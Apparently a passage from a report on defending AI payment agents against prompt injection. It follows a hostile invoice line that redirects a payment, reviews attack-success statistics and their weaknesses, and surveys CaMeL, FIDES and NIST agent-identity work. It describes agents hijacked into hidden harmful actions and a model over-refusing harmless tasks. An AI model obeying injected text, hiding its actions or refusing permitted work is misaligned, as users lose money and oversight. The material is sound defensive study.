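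Hardy explained that the compiler "serves two masters". It had some authority from the customer and some from the operators, and no way to specify which it was using for a particular file. He solved this with capabilities, because a capability both identifies a file and grants access to it. The customer would have had to give the compiler a capability for the output file, and had none for the billing records.

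The payment agent is a confused deputy in much the same way. The thief can't make payments but gives an account number to an agent that can, and the payment system checks only the agent's authority. The security company Semgrep expects agents to make such cases more common, and its *Security Like It's 1977* (2026) recommends capabilities as the remedy.

The analogy is weaker in other respects. Hardy's compiler followed its code and wrote the output to the file the customer had named, so only the file name was harmful. Injected text can change the agent's whole course of action, for example by making it email the supplier list when Dana asked only for a payment.

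Capabilities are also less effective for an agent than for a conventional program. Hardy's compiler would have used the customer's capability for the customer's output and its own for the statistics, because its code would have specified which to use. In an ordinary agent, the language model chooses which capability to use, and injected text can influence that choice. If the agent holds capabilities to pay ten invoices, a line in one invoice may affect what it does with the other nine.

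*On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, by Rajani, Garg and Rezk, formally defines freedom from confused deputy attacks and relates it to information-flow integrity, which concerns whether untrusted data can influence trusted actions. Several newer defenses for agents enforce a version of that integrity property.

### Making the model harder to fool

Booth and colleagues ask two separate questions about prompt injection: which controls help prevent it, and which can minimize its impact once it has happened. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe the main ways to prevent it:

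- **Training.** Developers train the model on examples so that it learns to follow its user's instructions and resist those in less trusted text.
- **Filtering.** A separate model reads the invoice before the agent does and removes or rewrites anything that looks like a hostile instruction.
- **Marking.** The application marks or encodes outside text so that the model can recognize it more easily, or repeats Dana's request after the text.

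Companies can add these measures without redesigning the agent. With a filter, an attacker also has to get past two models instead of one. But every method depends on a model judging text correctly, so none can guarantee that an injection will fail. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues compare the problem to image recognition, where researchers have tried for more than a decade to stop small, deliberate changes to a picture from making a model misidentify it.

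Caution can also lead a model to refuse harmless tasks. In one test by Peters-Gill and colleagues, Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of 97 harmless tasks, none of which contained an injection. They suspect that the model associated the test environment with attacks, in which case it might refuse less often in ordinary work.

*Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports on research in which training on more attacks made agents easier to hijack. A large collection of successful attacks may consist mostly of one attack repeated with small changes.

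### How often attacks succeed

Gray Swan, an AI security company, runs a public competition in which people try to hijack agents with indirect injections. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made 271,588 attempts against 13 models, of which 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. An attack usually counted as a success only if the agent took the harmful action and its final answer hid this from the user. Several co-authors work for companies whose models were tested.

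Gray Swan launched a separate tracker in December 2026. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, it measures how often attackers compromise a model within 15 attacks. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives the same figures for the two most resistant models and the least resistant one.

| Test | What the percentage measures | Most resistant | Least resistant |
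|---|---|---|---|
| Competition, published March 2026 | Successful attempts, with repeated attempts allowed | Claude Opus 4.5, 0.5% | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8.5% |
| Tracker, December 2026 | Compromises within 15 attacks | Gemini 4 Argon, 2.3%; Gemini 4 Carbon, 2.5% | Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, 94.3% |

The two rows aren't directly comparable because an attacker with 15 attacks has more chances than an attacker with one. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

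1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success, a thief who sends 100 hostile invoices has about a 39% chance of succeeding at least once. This calculation assumes that attempts are independent, which real ones aren't, but in the competition the number of successes against each model rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts.

The competition probably made attacks easier than they would be in practice, because participants could see the conversation before writing their text and knew the exact action they had to cause. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their figures as an upper bound on how vulnerable an agent is within a single turn, not as an estimate of how often real attacks succeed.

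Low attack success rates on fixed tests can also be misleading. In tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues, GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks without any special defense, but the researchers warn that stronger attacks might succeed. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the company trained an automated attacker to find weaknesses because its latest models had already saturated the usual tests. Dziemian and colleagues note that attackers who adapt to a particular defense have defeated many published defenses, including some previously reported to have stopped every attack.

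Gray Swan has continued the competition to keep it current. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists rounds in April, June, July and August 2026, with scenarios that include unintended financial transactions.

### CaMeL and the changed account number

If some injections will always succeed, the company needs to limit what they can do. Google DeepMind's CaMeL does this by keeping untrusted text away from the model that plans the agent's actions. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) describe how it works in *CaMeLoT*. For invoice 1047, the steps might be:

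1. A planning model receives Dana's request and a description of the tools, but not the invoice. It writes a short program that sets out every tool call the agent may make.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program. It reads the invoice file and stores the text in a variable. The planning model never sees the text.
3. The program needs an account number, so the interpreter gives the text to a second model that has no tools. The hostile line fools this model, which returns the account ending 6631.
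4. The interpreter tags the number with its source, the invoice file, and with a list of who may read it. Anything calculated from the number inherits these tags.
5. Before making the payment, the interpreter gives the proposed call and its tags to a policy, which allows or refuses it.

The program might look like this:

```
text    = read_invoice_file("1047")
account = reading_model("Find the account number", text)
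pay(invoice="1047", amount=4800, account=account)
```

The hostile line can't make the agent email the supplier list, because the program has no email step. It can still change the account number, so the policy has to prevent that. Nikolaou and colleagues write a suitable rule as

AG(call_send_money ⇒ ¬(recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted))

"AG" means "at every point on every possible path", and "tainted" means derived from an untrusted source. The agent may therefore send money only if neither the recipient nor the amount came from untrusted text. The amount came from Dana, but the account number came from the invoice, so CaMeL refuses the payment even though the injection fooled a model.

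A better program would get the account number from the supplier register:

```
supplier = invoice_system.supplier("1047")
account  = supplier_register.account(supplier)
pay(invoice="1047", amount=4800, account=account)
```

If the company trusts both systems, the rule permits this payment and the money goes to the account ending 2208. CaMeL can't check whether that trust is justified. If a thief had already changed the register, the false account number would still be tagged as trusted.

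Tracking the tags correctly is also difficult. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) shows that CaMeL could treat an untrusted value as trusted after the value was inserted into text. The paper also shows that secrets could leak through choices that CaMeL's tags didn't fully track.

CaMeL checks its policy one call at a time, so it detects a forbidden step only when the program reaches it. It also has no natural way to express rules about the whole task, such as "if the agent opens a dispute, it must close it or pass it to a manager". Nikolaou and colleagues' extension, CaMeLoT, examines every path through the program before any tool runs. If a path breaks a rule, CaMeLoT sends the planning model an example and requests a corrected program. It simplifies loops in order to examine every path, so it may sometimes reject a safe program.

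### Labels in FIDES

FIDES, the Microsoft system that Costa and colleagues describe, also tracks where data came from. Its planning model can choose its next step after seeing some results, whereas CaMeL's has to write the program in advance. Each piece of data has a label for trust and a label for secrecy. When the agent combines two pieces, the result is untrusted if either one was, and only people who may read both may read the result:

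trusted + untrusted = untrusted

{Dana, Ali, Mei} ∩ {Ali, Mei, Tom} = {Ali, Mei}

A policy can then require trusted data for any action with serious consequences. Another can let the agent send data only if every recipient is allowed to read it.

FIDES hides untrusted results in variables, so reading an invoice doesn't immediately make the whole conversation untrusted. If the planning model needs information from the invoice, it can query an isolated model that is restricted to a limited set of answers. For example, the query "Does this invoice mention a late fee?" can return only "yes" or "no". This leaves almost no room for a hostile instruction, though a false answer could still lead the agent to take the wrong action.

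The company could likewise limit the account number to those in the supplier register. The hostile line might still make the isolated model choose the wrong supplier's account, but the model could choose the thief's only if the thief was also a registered supplier.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo's simulated tasks. Against an ordinary agent, 152 injections succeeded. Asking the model beforehand to switch off any tools it didn't need reduced this to 20. With FIDES and its policies, none succeeded, after the researchers excluded three cases they considered harmless or wrongly scored. They had labeled as untrusted exactly the fields where AgentDojo places attacks, whereas a real company has to decide which fields to distrust without knowing where attacks will appear.

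### The cost in completed tasks

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL, in its original results, eliminated nearly all of AgentDojo's injections with "comparable task performance". Garby and colleagues found a much larger drop in task performance when they reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks. They also tested their own agent, Randori, which tracks data in a similar way.

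| System and model | Banking tasks completed, policy checks off | Policy checks on | Successful injections, policy checks on |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, GPT-5.2 | 66.7% | 37.5% | 0 of 231 finished runs |
| CaMeL, MiMo-v2.5 | 70.8% | 37.5% | 0 of 357 finished runs |
| Ordinary agent, GPT-4o | 98.8% | 37.5% | 0 |
| FIDES, GPT-4o | 65.0% | 52.5% | 0 |
| Randori, GPT-5.2 | Always on | 75.0% | 2 of 432 runs |

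The first two columns of percentages are for tasks without attacks. The figures for the ordinary agent and FIDES come from Costa and colleagues. All the percentages are imprecise because there were only 16 tasks. For example, the 95% confidence interval for CaMeL's 37.5% runs from about 11% to 64%.

CaMeL's fixed plan provided most of the protection in these tests. Even with its policy checks off, only 5 of 622 finished runs ended in a successful injection. AgentDojo has 144 pairings of a banking task with an attack, and in 97 of them the attack needed a step that the plan would never contain. The checks matter for the other 47, where an attacker might succeed by changing a value such as an account number. An attacker who knew how CaMeL worked would presumably concentrate on those.

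Some of the lost tasks require actions that the policies are designed to block. Several banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and then pay or change something according to its contents. A strict policy can't allow this, even if the file is harmless.

Randori does better because its planning model can endorse untrusted data, which means stating in the program that a particular untrusted value may be used for a trusted action. The model must make endorsements before it reads any outside text, so an injection can't trigger one. Without endorsement, Randori's completion rate with one model fell from 75.0% to 62.5%. Each endorsement is a deliberate gap in the defense, so the company needs to review it.

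Other tasks fail because planning in advance is hard. CaMeL's planning model has to write code that handles a tool's output without having seen it. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add a description of the output format to every tool. In their tests on industrial tasks, CaMeL reduced the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. The reduction was 13.4 points for the two strongest, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. They had set no policies, so the whole reduction came from the way CaMeL plans and handles data. Better models may therefore make the drop smaller, but they won't help with tasks that a policy forbids.

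### When one agent instructs another

CaMeL's protection can also fail when one agent passes text to another. Suppose the payment agent asks the lookup agent to check a supplier and includes text from the invoice in its message. The payment agent has treated that text as untrusted, but the lookup agent receives it as part of a request from its principal. The lookup agent's planning model therefore reads the text and may follow a malicious instruction in it.

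Peters-Gill and colleagues showed that this can happen even if every agent uses CaMeL. They also proved that, under mild assumptions about what users may ask, any hierarchy of two or more such agents with at least one untrusted source has this weakness.

Their solution resembles the remedy for SQL injection. An agent sends its instruction and any outside data separately, and the receiving agent's planning model sees only the instruction. The interpreter blocks any instruction that depends on a tool's output. They tested this on a version of AgentDojo divided among several agents, with 949 attacks against each of five models:

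| Defense | Average share of attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 12.9% |
| CaMeL in each agent | 0.2% |
| CaMeL with separate instructions and data | 0.0% |

On the industrial tasks, sending the data separately reduced performance by only another 3.2 percentage points on average. This method works only if every agent in the chain follows the same rules, and a company can't easily ensure that a supplier's agent does.

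### Simpler designs

A company can avoid much of this machinery if its agent has a narrow job. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues start from one rule, which is that after an agent has taken in untrusted text, it must be impossible for that text to trigger an action with harmful side effects. They describe six designs that apply the rule to different degrees:

| Design | How the payment agent might use it | What hostile text in an invoice could still do |
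|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model turns Dana's message into one of a few fixed commands and never sees the results | Nothing through the model |
| Plan, then execute | The model lists its tool calls before reading the invoice | Change the details of a call, such as the account |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each file and answers only "invoice" or "not an invoice" | Cause a wrong answer about that file |
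| Dual model | One model plans, and another without tools reads the invoice | Change a value that the second model returns |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program first, as in CaMeL | The same, unless a policy checks the value |
| Context minimization | The application removes text from the conversation once the model no longer needs it | Influence any step before the application removes it |

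For Dana's routine invoices, the action selector is the best choice. "Pay invoice 1047" can become a fixed command that gets the amount and the account from the company's records, so the model doesn't need to read the supplier's file. But the agent can't handle anything unusual, such as a supplier's question about a partial refund.

Security specialists at Amazon's cloud business and the SANS Institute, a security training organization, advise companies not to let one agent combine access to sensitive data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally, according to Help Net Security's *Your AI agent’s system prompt is not a security control*. An agent with all three can read a hostile instruction, find sensitive data and send it out.

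The rule is easy to apply when someone is choosing an agent's tools, but it mainly protects against data theft. An agent with no access to sensitive data could still read a hostile invoice and send $4,800 to the wrong account. For payments, the company needs to separate untrusted text from the ability to make payments. Splitting the work between two agents won't achieve this if one forwards the text to the other.

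### An invoice with no hidden instruction

An attacker may be able to mislead an agent without giving it an instruction. Suppose a thief intercepts an invoice and replaces only the account number. The altered invoice looks like any other and contains nothing for a filter to detect, so the agent could pay the thief, as a human clerk could.

If Dana asks the agent to pay invoice 1047 and the policy requires an account from the register, the altered number is harmless. But if she says, "Pay the attached bill as it instructs," she has told the agent to take the recipient and the amount from the document. The agent can either refuse to trust the document, which makes the task impossible, or trust it and pay the thief.

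Both of Randori's failures were of this type. The task was to read a file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Garby and colleagues report that an attack succeeded against CaMeL in the same way, and that its developers considered it outside what the system was meant to stop. Labels that record where an account number came from can't show whether the document has been falsified.

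A company needs an independent way to check the document. If the bank account has changed, staff can phone the supplier on a number they already have, then update the register. A digital signature would detect a change made after the supplier signed the invoice, but not a false invoice from a thief who controlled the supplier's systems.

### Does strict authorization make injection harmless?

Some companies argue that preventing injection matters less if an agent's permissions are tight enough. SpruceID told NIST that even when hostile inputs succeed, the resulting actions should be "constrained, observable, and attributable". *Bounded Agents*, a 2026 paper, tested controls outside the model on the assumption that an attacker had already compromised it. The researchers inserted malicious tool calls directly instead of trying to fool the model. This is a useful way to test authorization because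 the result doesn't depend on how well the model resists injection. The paper also reports that the controls lowered the task completion rate by 8.6 percentage points, even with simulated human approval for some of the blocked actions.

Strict authorization limits the damage. If the payment system only caps payments at $5,000 each and $20,000 a day, a thief who goes unnoticed for five days can take at most $100,000. If it also requires payments to go to the registered account, as the company's Cedar rule does, the line in invoice 1047 can't redirect the money.

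Some permitted actions can still do harm. A supplier could add a line that makes the agent pay that supplier's approved invoices first and use up the daily limit, leaving another supplier's urgent invoice unpaid. If the agent may also update the supplier register when a supplier reports a new account, injected text could make it register the thief's account and then pay into it. Both steps would be permitted, and the payment would pass the account check.

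The competition included harms of this kind. In one scenario, the harm was that an agent sorting email marked a message about an important contract deadline as read and left it out of its summary. An email assistant needs permission to do both. Narrower permissions would prevent the harm only by blocking part of the agent's normal work.

SpruceID's other two conditions are also harder to meet than they seem. The user usually sees only the agent's final answer, which may hide the harmful action. A record of every tool call may exist, but Dziemian and colleagues point out that such records are often too long and complex for people to inspect effectively. Attribution identifies the payment agent and Dana, not the person who wrote the hostile line.

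To trace that line, the company needs to record the provenance of each value, meaning where it came from. Booth and colleagues list this among NIST's areas of interest, both for users' prompts and for other data, so that systems can use it when deciding what an agent may do. A provenance record for the stolen payment might be:

```
invoice   1047          from Dana's message
amount    4800.00       from Dana's message
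account   ending 6631   from invoice file 1047 (untrusted)
```

A payment system that received this record could refuse the payment, and an investigator could see at once which document to examine. An ordinary agent can't reliably produce such a record because its model has read the whole conversation, so the only safe description of the account number's source is "everything read so far". CaMeL and FIDES can be more specific because they hide the invoice from the planning model and track its contents separately.

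## What NIST's agent-identity work covers

No NIST rule requires Dana's company to record where an account number came from. Booth and colleagues list provenance only as something their project might explore, and most of their concept paper is equally tentative. They wrote it for the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), the part of NIST that builds example systems from commercial products and publishes the details. NIST released the paper on February 5, 2026, and took comments until April 2.

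The concept paper sets no requirements, so a company can't comply with it or violate it. Booth and colleagues ask what problems agents cause, which standards might help, and whether a laboratory demonstration would be the best response. NIST (2026) catalogs the paper as an initial public draft and doesn't link it to any of its families of security controls. One reader who commented on NIST's August blog post described a product as "remarkably NIST compliant (46/47 right now)", but those 47 items aren't requirements from the concept paper.

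### The six groups of questions

| Group | What Booth and colleagues ask | The same question for the payment agent |
|---|---|---|
| General | How do companies use agents, and how do AI agents differ from other software? | Why not use an ordinary payment program? |
| Identification | What information does an agent's identity need, and should it last or change with each task? | Is Thursday's agent the same one as Monday's? |
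| Authentication | What counts as strong authentication, and how should companies issue, update and revoke keys? | Is a bearer token enough? |
| Authorization | How can an agent prove its authority for a specific action, and how can a company set least privilege in advance? | May the agent pay this invoice for Dana? |
| Auditing and non-repudiation | How can agents keep tamper-proof logs, and how can a company tie their actions to a person's authorization? | Can Dana deny having approved the payment? |
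| Prompt injection | Which controls prevent it, and which limit the damage afterward? | What can a line in an invoice make the agent do? |

Seven of the main questions are about authorization, and no other technical group has more than two. They include questions about delegation, binding an agent's identity to a human approver's, and how an agent might convey the intent of its actions. Another is whether access rules can change while an agent is working, for example when it gains a new tool.

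Booth and colleagues also name five areas of interest for the project:

- **Identification:** distinguishing agents from people, and managing what each agent may do, from actions that a person must approve to fully autonomous ones.
- **Authorization:** granting rights through OAuth and access policies, and enforcing decisions based on the agent's identity.
- **Access delegation:** linking agents to particular users, so that someone remains accountable.
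- **Logging and transparency:** linking each action to the agent that took it, and making the results visible.
- **Tracking data flows:** recording where prompts and other inputs came from, for use in decisions about risk and access.

Prompt injection has its own group of questions but isn't one of the five areas, although data-flow tracking would help against it. Non-repudiation isn't named as an area either, so the NCCoE could cover all five well and still leave Dana able to deny that she approved a particular payment.

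### Standards, uses and exclusions

The project is considering six standards. Five are the Model Context Protocol for connecting to tools, OAuth for access tokens, OpenID Connect for logins, SPIFFE for naming software, and NGAC for access rules. The sixth is the System for Cross-domain Identity Management (SCIM), which creates, updates and removes accounts across many systems but doesn't authenticate agents or authorize their actions. If Dana's company retired the payment agent, SCIM could remove its accounts from the invoice system, the payment system and the supplier register, so nobody would have to remember each one.

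NIST would also apply its own guidelines on digital identity, token protection and zero trust. Zero trust is the principle that a system shouldn't trust a caller just because the caller is inside the company's network.

These standards and guidelines mostly concern who is calling and what the caller may do. The list has no standard for three things the company would need: conditional requests to avoid paying a cancelled invoice, idempotency keys to avoid paying twice, and signed payment approvals to prove what Dana had approved. Booth and colleagues did invite suggestions for other standards.

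They propose three possible uses, all inside an enterprise, where the company has more control over its agents and the systems they use:

1. **Everyday staff work**, such as managing calendars, writing policy documents and recommending decisions.
2. **Security**, where agents analyze security data and then recommend or take action. NIST considers the risk higher here because the data is sensitive.
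3. **Software development**, where agents work in the automated systems that build and release code.

The payment agent best fits the first use, although none of NIST's examples involves moving money. That may help explain why the paper has no question about transaction size.

The initial project excludes systems that only use a model or look up documents, as well as external agents from untrusted sources. If a supplier's agent contacted Dana's company about an overdue invoice, the project wouldn't address how to identify it or manage its access. The payment agent would still be in scope when it read a hostile invoice from that supplier, because the company runs that agent itself. Booth and colleagues say later versions could cover public-facing agents and those that individuals use.

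### Comments, a warning and ten tenets

The paper received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the description of a November 10 conference session. Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* puts the number at about 650 emails, most with dozens of pages of attachments. Galluzzo, who co-wrote the paper, told another conference that NIST asked for so much feedback because standards are normally much more mature when it starts this kind of work.

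On August 27, NIST published *Back to the Future*, a post that draws on those comments, and presented it as a reminder of old lessons. It warns against sharing credentials, using long-lived keys, granting broad access, running agents under users' own accounts, and relying too heavily on human approval. Its main advice is to compare existing identity systems with current standards and fix the weaknesses before agents make them worse.

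The post also mentioned standards and drafts that weren't in the February list, including DPoP, Rich Authorization Requests, Transaction Tokens and AuthZEN. Of these, Rich Authorization Requests and Transaction Tokens can describe an individual payment.

In September, there were reports of an NCCoE demonstration on software development, the third of the proposed uses. NIST's newer pages use "super intelligence", or "SI", in place of "AI". Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* attributes this to a September executive order that prescribed the term for federal agencies. The project's web page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, uses "SI" even for software that only generates text and graphics, so the new term doesn't mean that the project now concerns more powerful systems.

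The same page announces a summary of the comments and an online resource hub. The NCCoE no longer sets a fixed comment period for the project. It plans to release material in stages and review feedback as it arrives.

On October 27, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, published ten tenets for enterprise and consumer agents. Biometric Update summarizes them together instead of listing all ten. According to its account, a company that followed them would:

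- give every agent an accountable identity of its own, separate from the people and systems it works for
- be able to trace each agent to whoever launched it
- keep the agent's access minimal, temporary and revocable
- involve people when the stakes rise
- keep what an agent is permitted to do separate from what it decides to try
- record the agent's actions in a tamper-evident trail that the agent can't alter.

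NIST intends the tenets to work together. In Biometric Update's example, stopping a confused deputy takes delegation, least privilege, separate policies and deterministic access decisions. A deterministic decision is always the same for the same request, rules and recorded facts.

For invoice 1047, delegation would link the payment to Dana, and least privilege would limit the agent to approved invoices. Keeping the policy separate would prevent the hostile line in the invoice from changing the rules. If the company had written a rule about accounts, a deterministic check would refuse the account ending 6631 every time.

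The tenets are design goals, so a company would still have to decide what "minimal" or "temporary" meant for its own agent. Companies are supposed to apply the tenets according to the risk of an agent's transactions, its environment, and the data and tools it can use. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet every tenet, and plans to work on the gaps through demonstrations in enterprise and consumer settings.

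The final product will be a practice guide in NIST's SP 1800 series, with example architectures, build details and lessons from the laboratory. Dana's company would probably get more help from the guide than from the tenets, because its engineers could examine a working system. They couldn't assume a copy of that system would be safe, and the concept paper's disclaimer makes each organization responsible for assessing its own risks.

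### What commenters disputed

The main dispute is whether agents need new identity systems or better use of existing ones. Galluzzo said respondents were divided, but more favored evolving existing systems over building new ones, according to Biometric Update. The Cybersecurity Coalition also took this view in comments to NIST on AI agents, the Center for Cybersecurity Policy reports. The coalition argued that NIST already has a solid set of standards for protecting software and AI, and that new work should focus on what is unique to agents.

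Aegis Labs (2026) took the opposite position in its response to the concept paper, arguing that agents need their own authorization model. Engineers designed today's identity systems for people and for service accounts, the logins that ordinary programs use. Aegis Labs argues that agents are a third kind of actor, and it has set out a model for them in its specifications.

NIST has sided with evolving current standards. In its August post, it calls today's standards and best practices "the foundation" for future agent protocols. The number of respondents on each side is weak evidence of who is right, especially since companies that sell existing identity products benefit if NIST keeps the current standards.

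NIST has the better case on identity and delegation, because OAuth and SPIFFE can already name an agent and link it to Dana. Aegis Labs has a stronger point about prompt injection, since a correctly identified and authorized agent may still be following a stranger's instructions. But CaMeL and FIDES deal with that problem by tracking data, and it isn't clear that a new category of identity would add much.

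A commenter from Hushmesh, an identity-architecture company, raised a different objection under the August post. A bank that accepts requests from the payment agent relies on the authorization server of the agent's company, the server's administrators and its key storage, but the token doesn't let the bank check any of these. If the payment agent uses another firm's lookup agent, the bank also relies on that firm's systems. Hushmesh wants cryptographic links that would make these dependencies verifiable. NIST has postponed the hardest form of this problem by excluding untrusted external agents.

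Other commenters wanted a wider scope. A commenter writing as astral100 (2026) asked NIST to include decentralized identifiers (a web standard for names that don't depend on a central registry) and the AT Protocol as a working example of agent identity on an open network. The August post mentions neither. NIST did decide to include consumer uses, which the concept paper had left for later.

Some responses proposed complete designs. Project Navi's design for software development agents divides the system into three containers: an untrusted agent, a hardened broker and a privileged runner. It also includes "capability leases" and a procedure for obtaining a person's informed consent. A similar design for payments might let the agent propose a payment, have the broker check it, and give only the runner access to the bank. This resembles the NIST tenet on separating what an agent may do from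 what it tries to do. SpruceID would assign an identity and capabilities to the environment in which an agent runs, much as companies now assign storage and computing power to software containers.

A commenter from Atsign, which develops open-source identity software, doubted that guidance would change much, arguing that people adopted the practices NIST criticized because each was "the fastest way to get an agent working on a Friday afternoon". The practice guide could help if following its example takes less work than pasting a key into a file.

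The OpenID Foundation told NIST that people and agents expect fine-grained results from identity systems that are still maturing. NIST largely concedes this by stating that today's technology can't fully satisfy the tenets.

### How the work matches the controls

| Control | February concept paper | August post and October tenets | Left to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authentication | Strong authentication and key management | Separate agent identities and short-lived credentials | What an agent's name refers to |
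| Delegation | Acting on behalf of a user | Authority that narrows at each hop, and a link to whoever launched the agent | Totals shared by several agents |
| Authorization | Least privilege and proof of authority for an action | Detailed permissions and deterministic decisions | The rules themselves |
| Auditing | Tamper-proof logs of actions and intent | A trail that the agent can't alter | Finding actions that nobody logged |
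| Non-repudiation | A link to human authorization | Warnings about shared credentials and reflexive approval | Keeping what Dana saw and signed |
| Prompt injection | Prevention and damage limits | Permissions kept separate from the agent's choices | Deciding which sources to trust |

Biometric Update describes prompt injection as untrusted input that tricks an agent into "expanding its own reach". That description covers a hostile invoice that makes the payment agent grant itself access to the supplier list. It fits the payment to the account ending 6631 less well, because there the agent used a permission it already had to pay the wrong person.

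### Unauthorized, oversized, stale and irreconcilable payments

NIST's work is most useful against unauthorized actions. A company that followed it would have tools to refuse the payment to Harrow Supplies, the firm its purchasing team never approved. The company would still have to write the rule about approved suppliers and ensure that every payment was checked against it.

The other failures receive much less attention. The concept paper's questions don't mention transaction size, stale data or reconciliation. The August post doesn't discuss them as separate problems, and Biometric Update's account of the tenets doesn't mention them either. Some of NIST's material comes close:

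| Failure | Example | Closest NIST material | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversized | The agent pays $48,000 instead of $4,800 | Narrower access, and people involved when the stakes rise | A cap on each payment and a shared daily total |
| Stale | The agent pays an invoice that someone cancelled two minutes earlier | Access rules that change with the agent's context, and revocable access | A check that the invoice hasn't changed |
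| Irreconcilable | The bank sends two payments, but the agent's log has one | Tamper-evident logs and visible outcomes | Matching the log with the bank's records |

The August post suggests narrower access to keep agents from deleting entire datasets, but an agent that needs to delete one row may still have permission to delete them all. Involving people when the stakes rise would probably stop the $48,000 payment if the company defined "stakes" by amount, but it might not stop nine payments of $4,900, because each would look routine.

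NIST's material covers stale permissions better than stale facts. For example, cancelling an invoice doesn't invalidate the agent's token, even if the token is short-lived. NGAC's event-driven policy updates could help, but NIST mentions that feature without applying it to this problem.

Readers of the August post noticed part of the gap. One pointed out that a company can know every identity and have valid authorizations throughout, yet still lose track of whether the agent is acting within the authority it first received. The Atsign commenter added that revocation has to cover data the agent has already received. If the company revokes the payment agent's access at 10:04, a copy of the invoice remains in the agent's conversation.

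A tamper-evident log wouldn't have revealed the duplicate payment for invoice 1047, because the agent's application never logged the first request. The concept paper discusses making outcomes visible, which could lead the NCCoE to demonstrate logs that include the bank's result. Someone would still have to compare the bank's records with the application's.

An identity project can reasonably leave spending limits and bank reconciliation to payment engineers and accountants, who have their own methods. But a company might mistake the tenets for a complete list of what its payment agent needs.

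### Related government work

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. It supports industry-led standards and open-source protocols for agents, as well as research into agent security and identity. The initiative is meant to influence future standards, while the NCCoE project mainly tries to show companies how to use standards that exist or are well under way. CAISI also asked the public for information about securing agents. Booth and colleagues describe their questions as complementary to that request but distinct from it.

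A separate NIST team is writing control overlays for AI systems in a project called COSAiS. Each overlay adapts SP 800-53, NIST's catalog of security and privacy controls, to a particular kind of system. IDMWORKS, an identity-systems consulting firm, reports that two of the project's five use cases are single-agent and multi-agent systems.

The overlays could work more like a checklist for companies than the tenets do. SP 800-53 already includes controls for least privilege, separation of duties and non-repudiation. An overlay could specify, for example, that an agent that proposes a payment must not be able to change the supplier register.

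On May 1, 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its counterparts in the United Kingdom, Australia, Canada and New Zealand published guidance on adopting AI agents carefully. The agencies warn about privilege creep, unpredictable behavior and gaps in activity records, according to *Agentic AI Raises the Stakes for Federal Identity Governance* by Apostolu, who works for Okta, a company that sells identity software. They recommend starting with controlled deployments, limiting access to sensitive resources, and managing agents through existing security processes.

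This adds advice on the order of steps, which the NCCoE's documents mostly lack. Dana's company could let the agent prepare payments for a month while staff sent them. Staff could compare the agent's proposals with what they actually paid and learn how often it was wrong before it could lose any money. The company could then let the agent make small payments to long-standing suppliers.

*What the NSA Agentic AI Advisory Actually Requires*, from the authorization company Permit.io, describes a US National Security Agency (NSA) advisory that appears to be the same guidance. The advisory discusses hidden delegation chains, agents that create further agents, and fragmented logs that make it hard to establish what caused an action. The issue of fragmented logs is closer to the reconciliation problem than any of the concept paper's questions.

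In mid-October, NIST, NSA and CISA also published practices for handling incidents during the training and evaluation of highly capable agents. An executive at the security company Mitiga criticized the document in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*. The practices are mainly for organizations that train or evaluate such agents, although many of the recent incidents harmed outsiders. The practices recommend monitoring the model, the software around it, the host computer and the network, but don't mention identities, OAuth grants or API tokens in that list.

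The Mitiga executive wants companies to rely on logs from the systems that agents act on, and to treat an agent's own report of what it did as an unverified claim. For the payment agent, those logs would come from the payment system and the bank. The October document also classifies actions caused by a hostile prompt injection as instructed, so its definition of a control incident excludes them. If an agent followed the line in invoice 1047 and paid the account ending 6631, the payment would not count as a control incident under that definition.
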